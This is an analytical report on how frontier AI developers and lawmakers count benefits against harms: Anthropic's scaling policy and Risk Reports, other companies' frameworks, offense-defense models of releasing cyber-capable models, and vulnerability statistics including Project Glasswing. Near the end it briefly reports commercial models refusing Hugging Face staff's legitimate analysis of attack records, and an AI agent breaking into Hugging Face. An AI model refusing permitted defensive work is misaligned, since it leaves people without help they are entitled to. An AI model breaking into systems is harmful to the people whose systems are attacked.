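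The collective-action argument combines a claim about the baseline with a claim about benefits. The baseline claim is that other companies would create much of the risk anyway, so Anthropic's marginal risk is smaller than the total. The benefits claim is that Anthropic's presence makes other companies safer and governments better informed. In the net-harm rule, the benefits claim is about D, the harm prevented. It is much harder to verify than a count of blocked attacks because it depends on what other companies would have done if Anthropic had stopped.

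The policy has a stricter procedure for decisions based on the baseline claim. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report, decide what to do next, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

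A company that believes industry-wide risk is high, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', analyse the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But if it judged high risk acceptable purely because of the benefits, it would need only the two executives' approval. This is a gap, since an estimate of benefits is at least as easy to inflate as a comparison with competitors.

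### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* under the new policy in February 2026. The company rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it assessed: sabotage by AI systems, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

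Anthropic considered only marginal benefits, meaning what it can do as a leading AI company beyond what the industry would do anyway. It did not estimate lives saved or output gained. Some that it cited are benefits in the ordinary sense, such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Most concern the risks of AI itself, including its methods for making models behave as intended, its published defences against theft and misuse, and its advice to lawmakers. It barely considered what ordinary customers gain from Claude.

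Anthropic also described a possible downside that it could not measure. Its progress may help competitors, who can train models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, infer its methods, or attract investment because of its success. Anthropic wrote that it is not obvious whether faster AI development is good or bad overall, and treated this as a caveat to its low risk ratings. This effect could be larger than any of the listed benefits, so the cost-benefit conclusion is weakly supported. Anthropic acknowledged that its argument might have to rely more on the benefits if risks rose.

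Benefits had a more concrete role in the choice of safeguards. In February, Anthropic's filters against weapons work did not cover every use that could contribute to a novel weapon. The company thought that extending them to all such uses could seriously harm beneficial research in the life sciences, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. Version 3.4 nevertheless commits it to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon.

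Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) followed the same plan. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes how the company estimated the danger from novel weapons. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make one at 1–10%, that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and that a finished weapon is used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2% per decade for each group, so Anthropic's high-end total of one in 50 per decade is consistent with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers several of these figures too low, especially the chance of use.

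His summary gives no such numbers for the benefits, which include Anthropic's support for state AI laws, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its safeguards, and its publication of risk information. Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. He replied that the company "cannot be objective" about this, though he granted that several of its claims have some merit.

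Anthropic's list of benefits includes its handling of Mythos Preview, which it first gave to selected organisations for defensive security work. But the report's core risks do not include misuse for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from public access to a model as strong as Mythos Preview at tens of billions of dollars a year. To avoid misleading readers, a net-benefit account that counts a company's careful release of a cyber-capable model should also count the attacks that its public models make possible.

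The harm ratings are also disputed. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support the "very low" risk rating. Anthropic's conclusion about benefits and risks relied on the risks being low, so weak evidence for a low rating also weakens that conclusion.

### Criticism from GovAI

The most detailed assessment of the change is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive after studying it. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. If it had broken a promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They expect a much weaker reaction to a Risk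 Report in which the company concludes that the risk is too high but justifies release anyway.

Williams and Freund also doubt that the old promise was worth much. A footnote had always allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards because of what competitors were doing. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version also allowed it when a competitor was about to pass a limit without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If it had kept the promise and used the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a limit, which would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

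The new policy may not remove that last incentive. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a limit but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the limit or find a way around it. Anthropic revised two of its limits between the February and August reports, and said it wanted the one on novel weapons to match the threat better. If a model's usefulness ever influenced such a revision, Anthropic would be counting that usefulness twice, once in the revision and again in the Risk Report.

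Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) published proposals that would require frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks. Its chief executive has since outlined further legislation. Williams and Freund also suggest easy commitments that Anthropic could make alone, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

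Their complaint about self-reporting is the most relevant to counting benefits. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must seek outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the limit for automated AI research. In April, after this complaint, Anthropic (2026) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, though the trust had not requested one for the August report. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had met the limit for automated AI research, so a heavily redacted report on models that have crossed it now requires an outside review.

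METR has also reviewed part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Under version 3.4, required reviewers must comment on the information provided, the strength of the reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce risk. Benefits are not a separate topic, so a reviewer could meet these requirements without examining benefits.

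### Holding back general release

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

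Under the release pause, the decision to release a model depends only on harm, since the stated condition for ending the pause is better filters. The policy did not require this, and Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Users lose the benefits of new models during the pause. If competitors offer similar models, users lose less, but the pause also prevents less harm because attackers can use those models too.

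Amodei argues that developers can change the size of AI's risks through training, testing and safeguards, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether its benefits are worth its risks. This is a reasonable objection to comparing a model's benefits with its risks before considering safeguards, but a developer still has to decide how much risk to accept after adding them. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he wants its benefits, worries that authoritarian states would get ahead, and believes that companies can build AI safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

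### Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When Meta introduced the first version of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, it said it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release AI. The framework's limits, however, were based on harm. Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome if the company could not mitigate the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards such an outcome until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" restricts the limit on development to marginal risk, excluding harm that people could cause just as well with other tools.

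The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a test closer to the gross-harm rule. Before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, its safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI does not specify what probability of harm counts as "sufficiently" minimised, so its staff could let a model's usefulness affect that judgment without recording it. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

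Google DeepMind has considered benefits mainly when choosing safeguards. When it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it warned that stronger security can slow innovation and reduce access, and said it would try to balance these drawbacks against the risk. It later added that one company's security measures benefit society much less if other companies do not adopt them, which resembles Anthropic's collective-action argument. Under the September 2025 version, before a model that reaches a capability limit is launched externally, a review must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level.

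Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic, through its Risk Reports, was the only frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Outsiders are therefore less likely to see how much weight, if any, other companies give to benefits.

### Laws

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a risk estimate does not include benefits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells companies how they can meet their obligations under the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance what levels it will accept of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the public. It must define these levels at least partly by model capabilities, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable.

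The Code leaves it to each company to set and justify the levels, so benefits could influence where it sets them. But a company that subtracted economic gains from its risk estimate would depart from the Act's definition of risk.

California's SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents. The law neither requires nor forbids counting benefits. Its definition of catastrophic risk contains a marginal baseline, because it excludes harm from information a model gives out if that information is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so its promise to weigh benefits is voluntary.

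New York came closer to setting a standard for release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against the usefulness of the conduct, as the EPA had to do with chemicals before 2016. A developer could therefore have argued that a model's benefits made its risk reasonable. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

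### Rules and moments compared

| Document | Rule | Where benefits count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Gross harm, with a threshold in words | No stated role |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026), for itself | Net benefit, without figures | Decisions to continue development and deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026), for the industry | Gross harm | No stated role |
| Amodei, release pause (November 2026) | Gross harm | No stated role in ending the pause |
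| Meta, first framework (2025) | Limits based on harm, with a marginal baseline | Decisions on development and release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Gross harm after safeguards | No separate step |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Limits based on harm | Choice of safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Gross harm, against levels the company sets | Possibly in setting the levels |
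| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Set by the company | Left to the company |

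## Estimating what attackers and defenders each gain

None of these policies requires a company to estimate how many attacks or deaths its models prevent. The net-harm rule cannot work without that estimate, which is hard to produce because the value of a defence depends on what attackers are doing at the same time.

### Calculating net harm

To estimate net harm, analysts multiply the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm per success, as they do for gross harm. They do this once for a world without the model and once for a world where both attackers and defenders have it, then subtract the first result from the second.

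Suppose, to use invented figures, that criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year and that a new model would raise this to 1,500. Organisations that use the same model for defence can block half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If these organisations are the targets of 40% of the attacks, they block 300 of the 1,500, leaving 1,200. The gross harm is 500 additional attacks, and the net harm is 200. Calculating the two effects separately, by applying the defence to the original 1,000 attacks, would credit the model with preventing only 200 attacks and overstate the net harm as 300.

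The total also depends on timing and reach. If criminals start using the model in January and the defences are ready only in July, the year's total is 1,350 attacks instead of 1,200. Protection would have to cover two-thirds of the attacks to bring the total back to 1,000. Attacks also differ in the harm they do. If the protected organisations are banks and the unprotected ones are hospitals, a count of attacks will understate the net loss of life.

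Equal improvements for attackers and defenders need not cancel out. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's example, five flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI speeds up everything fourfold, including the appearance of flaws, the queue stays the same length but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. If defenders do not use AI, attackers exploit 13.23.

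Attackers exploit about 41% of flaws with or without the equal speed-up. Harm rises because Yun and colleagues assume there are four times as many flaws. If AI sped up patching but flaws kept appearing at the old rate, defenders would have capacity to spare. In a separate run that gave defenders twice the capacity needed to patch every new flaw, attackers exploited only about three flaws in a thousand. An estimate of net harm therefore needs a figure for how many new flaws AI will create or uncover, as well as figures for each side's skill.

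*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that a flaw may attract more attackers the longer it stays open. In its model, the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws.

### When knowledge helps defenders more

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Critics drew an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether that argument applies to AI research.

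Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what attackers gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they cannot use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". What the developer publishes affects who is in the zone. A scientific insight helps experts who nearly had it already, whereas working code also helps people with little skill.

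Defenders gain little from knowledge they already had or cannot use. Even new, usable knowledge helps them only if somebody works on a solution, an effective solution exists, and it is easy to spread. Software usually meets these conditions, since a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. In other cases there is no effective solution to spread. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine, and knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

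Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the locks than the software, because it exploits social habits that are hard to patch. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their framework leaves out economic growth and scientific progress, so it fits the net-harm rule but would need additions to serve the net-benefit rule.

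The case that disclosing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers is weaker now than in 2020. AI tools can compare a patched program with the old version and turn the difference into a working attack in hours, which once took days or weeks. A published fix therefore also helps attackers until users install it.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Economists and military analysts call the ease of attack relative to defence the offense-defense balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed that this balance can change when both sides do more of the same thing, though analysts often treat it as a fixed ratio.

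Their cyber model has a fixed stock of N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and the two sides always find equal numbers. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 the number is back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because at low levels the two sides mostly find different flaws, and at high levels the defender misses few.

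Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can fill them. They set out four conditions that together guarantee it: full protection at any one point stops an attack there, defenders can eventually protect every point, attackers can exploit gaps before then, and the whole attack fails if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors interfere with each other and defenders may never be able to protect every point. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of hits on the target, however large the arsenals become.

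This gives a reason to expect that net harm could rise with capability and then fall, which the first section only assumed in its invented figures. A regulator using the net-harm rule would want to know which side of the peak a model is on, but cannot work this out from the formula because nobody knows how many flaws exist. The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search, and that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Defenders do better than the formula predicts if both sides use similar tools, because the two sides will then tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer for the attacker.

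The peak also depends on both sides investing equally. If the attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 10, the attacker has 81 to use.

### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can try to give defenders an advantage by releasing the model to them first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this head start as a race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. In each round, each side completes its current step with a probability that depends on its AI model.

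If both sides complete a step half the time, the attacker is ready after four rounds on average and the defender ships a patch after seven. If a better model lets both complete every step on the first try, the attacker is ready after two rounds and the defender ships after four. Defenders are still behind, and users install the patch no faster than before. Landolt and colleagues found that releasing the model to everyone at once does not help defenders and can hurt them, and that withholding it from everyone gives them no lead. Giving defenders early access creates a lead.

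That conclusion assumes that attackers stay a generation behind throughout the period. It also relies on estimates of each side's skill made by a panel of language models instead of human experts. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) drops the first assumption and lets attackers obtain an equivalent elsewhere.

### Commey's four policies

Commey compares four policies for a model that is useful for both attack and defence. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it. Under the defender-first policy, selected defenders get it before everyone else. Under the other two policies, anyone can download the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

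If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can seek a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available. Defenders can also seek substitutes, though many have fewer ways of getting them.

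Commey gives each group a substitution rate, and the average wait for a substitute is one divided by the rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

After one year, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute for the restricted capability. Both groups start without it, and whichever finds a substitute sooner has longer to use it. Restriction therefore gives attackers the advantage in access, on average, exactly when their substitution rate is higher than the defenders'.

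Releasing the model gives each group only what it did not already have. At the one-year mark, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack the capability, so defenders gain more from release if the model is equally useful to both. Attackers gain more if defenders find substitutes faster than they do. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of the model in either case.

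Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this. They thought researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey counts foreign and competing releases among the substitutes, so each new open model strengthens the case for releasing the next. The Frontier Model Forum calls this moving baseline "risk creep". Commey's approach better describes what a single developer can achieve by withholding a model, while Shevlane and Dafoe's suits a regulator who can bind all developers.

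### The odds that a head start works

A defender-first period protects people only if the chosen defenders have their protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, a the attackers' substitution rate and w the length of the period in years. For each moment in the period, Commey multiplies the chance that defenders finish at that moment by the chance that attackers still have no substitute, then adds up the results. The sum is:

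chance of success = m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a) × w))

Commey's example assumes a one-year period, a deployment rate of 0.5 per year and a substitution rate of 4 per year, so defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. The first factor is 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, which gives defenders an 11% chance of being ready first. Lengthening the period barely helps, because even an unlimited one would give 11.1%. Doubling the deployment rate would raise the chance to about 20%. With the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 and substitution rate of 0.95, the chance over a one-year period is 70%.

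The baseline substitution rate may be too low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If attackers waited four to seven months on average, their substitution rate would be 1.7 to 3 a year, and the one-year period would succeed only 45% to 59% of the time.

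This is only a rough check because, as Commey points out, the gap between release dates differs from the time an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. The substitute may also be only partly as good. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart found that this Chinese model performs significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks.

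### Which policy wins

To rank the policies, Commey adds up harms and benefits over time, discounting future ones at 35% a year. Harm depends on the gap in capability between sophisticated attackers and defenders, and grows faster as the gap widens. Opportunistic misuse adds further harm. Releasing weights also carries a one-time loss, because nobody can recall copies. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control.

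Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges, and repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Baseline score | Combinations won, reference ranges | Combinations won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first period, then release | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
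| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Higher scores are better. In the baseline, a defender-first period of 1.72 years scores highest, but Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

The percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose, and all the inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the percentages are not probabilities. With the narrow ranges, controlled access is the best option in only 7.7% of combinations and minimal restrictions in 0.5%. An analyst could make controlled access look like a rare exception or a leading option by changing how far the inputs may vary.

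The result also depends more on some inputs than on others. Within the reference ranges, controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Faster substitution by attackers, the subject of the paper's title, has a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Raising the benefits of wider access reduces the share from 31.5% to 6.5%.

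That last result matters for the choice between the accounting rules because Commey's score is a form of net benefit. The net-harm rule would leave out privacy, competition and other benefits unrelated to security. Recalculating the baseline from Commey's formulas without those benefits gives −1.69 for controlled access and −2.08 for open weights with safeguards, which reverses their order. A two-year defender-first period scores −1.80 if the model's penalty for delay counts as a harm and −1.60 if it doesn't. So the baseline case for releasing the weights immediately, instead of controlling access, depends on the benefits unrelated to security.

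The discount rate could also skew the result. At 35% a year, harm ten years from now counts for about 3% as much as the same harm today, even though copies of the weights would still exist. Commey used the same rate in all the tests.

A real decision would need figures that nobody has yet measured. Commey lists six, including how long each side takes to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, how many attackers only an open release would enable, and how often safeguards obstruct legitimate defenders. Safeguards obstructed defenders in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face still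 recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted alternative ready for emergencies.

### Organisations that are slow to adopt defences

Many organisations would be slow to use a defensive tool even if they had it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organisations. They run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

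Many of these organisations have escaped serious attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by doing much of the criminals' work. In the formula for harm, this raises the number of attempts against organisations that already had a high chance of being breached, so their past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

An existing defence can fail because people are slow to use it. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers. In the same year, hackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a web application that its staff had not patched. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of the company's systems. AI could have helped build the inventory, but Equifax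 had been slow to act on the advice it already had.

Murphy and Stone do expect some benefits to reach slow adopters through their suppliers. If a software company uses AI to find and fix flaws, its customers gain when they install the update. Tools that monitor a company's network or catalogue its machines spread much less easily, because each company has to fit them to its own systems. Murphy and Stone argue that attacks will increase but do not estimate by how much.

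Commey's baseline model assumes that attackers and defenders can both use released weights immediately. In an extension that adds delays, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders early access only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers do. Defenders who adopt slowly are unlikely to do so.

The baseline also sets defenders' reach, meaning how widely they put the AI model to use, at 1.00 under open release, 0.48 for the selected group and 0.18 under controlled access. If reach under open release is below about 0.48 and everything else stays at the baseline, Commey's formulas rank immediate release with safeguards below controlled access, even with all the other benefits included. A defender-first period still ranks above both, but only because Commey's model assumes that the selected defenders keep their reach of 0.48 and need about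 five months on average to deploy protection.

Whether selected defenders can also protect slow adopters depends on whom the developer selects. A company that writes widely used software can protect slow adopters by fixing its own code, especially if updates install automatically. A bank that uses the model to guard its own network protects itself, but criminals may turn to an easier target. An estimate of prevented harm should therefore count the attacks stopped at each kind of organisation, including those without the new tools, and subtract any attacks that moved elsewhere.

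## Evidence from software security

The defensive benefits of AI are easiest to measure in software security, because flaws have catalogue numbers, fixes have release dates, and security firms list the flaws that attackers use. In 2026 AI tools found a record number of flaws. These data show how much of that work has protected anyone so far, and therefore how much benefit a regulator applying the net-harm rule could subtract from the harm today.

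### From discovery to installation

Whoever finds a flaw reports it to the maintainers of the program's code, who check the report, then write and release a fix. The flaw usually also gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known software flaws.

The defensive gain becomes real only when users install the fix. It protects the machines that have it when an attacker arrives, and it prevents harm only if the attacker would otherwise have used that flaw:

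prevented harm = flaws fixed × share of machines updated in time × chance that attackers would otherwise have used the flaw × harm if they had

Published figures cover the first factor fairly well, the second patchily and the last two hardly at all.

### More than 100,000 flaws, and the 1.4% that attackers use

The security firm VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws. In June, forecasters expected about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

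The CVE count measures how many flaws have been discovered, and a flaw that sat in old code for ten years was dangerous before it received a number. Part of the count's growth also comes from the CVE programme letting more organisations issue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploited flaws. A catalogue entry does not show that users have installed a fix, or even that a fix exists.

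In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) explains that VulnCheck estimates the share of flaws that attackers exploit by dividing the number it newly lists as exploited in a period by the number of CVEs published in that period. VulnCheck listed 495 in the first half of 2026, which gave 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers often begin using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the newly listed flaws include some published in earlier periods. The 1.4% is therefore not the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw published in 2026.

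The share of software flaws that attackers exploit depends on how it is defined. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws published that year. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, cites an estimate that about 5% of all published flaws are ever seen in attacks. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones, because looser rules for assigning CVE numbers inflated only the published total.

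The number of attacks can also grow while the percentage of flaws exploited stays steady. If 1.4% held for all 100,222 flaws, VulnCheck would have listed about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November, compared with 884 in the whole of 2025. Direct counts suggest a smaller rise. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by Cisco Talos, the threat research unit of the network company Cisco. Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. That list had grown by 324 entries in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 a year earlier, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

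The number of exploited flaws matters more for net harm than the percentage, and it has risen on each of these counts. The lists do not include how attackers found or used a flaw, so they cannot show whether AI caused the rise. They also do not measure damage, so a flaw used in one break-in counts as much as a flaw used in ten thousand.

Microsoft's figures come closer to showing a defensive gain, because its monthly releases include fixes for the flaws they disclose. The October release covered 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, 85 of them critical, and attackers had already exploited one. The September release covered 975, of which attackers had exploited three. Before June, the average was about 100 flaws a month. Still, nobody knows how many of the October flaws attackers would have found if Microsoft had not. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That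 would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders do better once both sides have searched thoroughly.

### Project Glasswing's ledger

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations its Mythos Preview model for defensive work. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which it reports to the maintainers. It publishes the results on a dashboard and in a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the details. No comparable public record exists for most defensive uses of AI.

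Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released by maintainers | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the one above, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside check. It warns that these may include false alarms.

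VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much less flattering figure of 217 fixes, the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger's 7,349 entries also include 4,866 flaws that Anthropic has reported but not marked as fixed, 193 it has yet to report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

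The figures of 217 and 629 are compatible. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and that 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of fixes, and it has also grown faster. VulnCheck complains that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard total rose from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629 in November.

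VulnCheck also reads the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That seems to be a mistake, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity has better evidence that others are finding the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them, so those 18 reports prevented no harm.

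Reported flaws are being fixed slowly, but the rate has improved. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (6%), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a notice Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list. By November the share was 12%.

Anthropic says human checking is the limiting step, and the maintainers who receive unchecked reports do much of that work. In October it started a free scanning service for projects that ask for it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he assessed, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided.

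Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure is not strictly comparable with that, because it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude also overrates severity. Where Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

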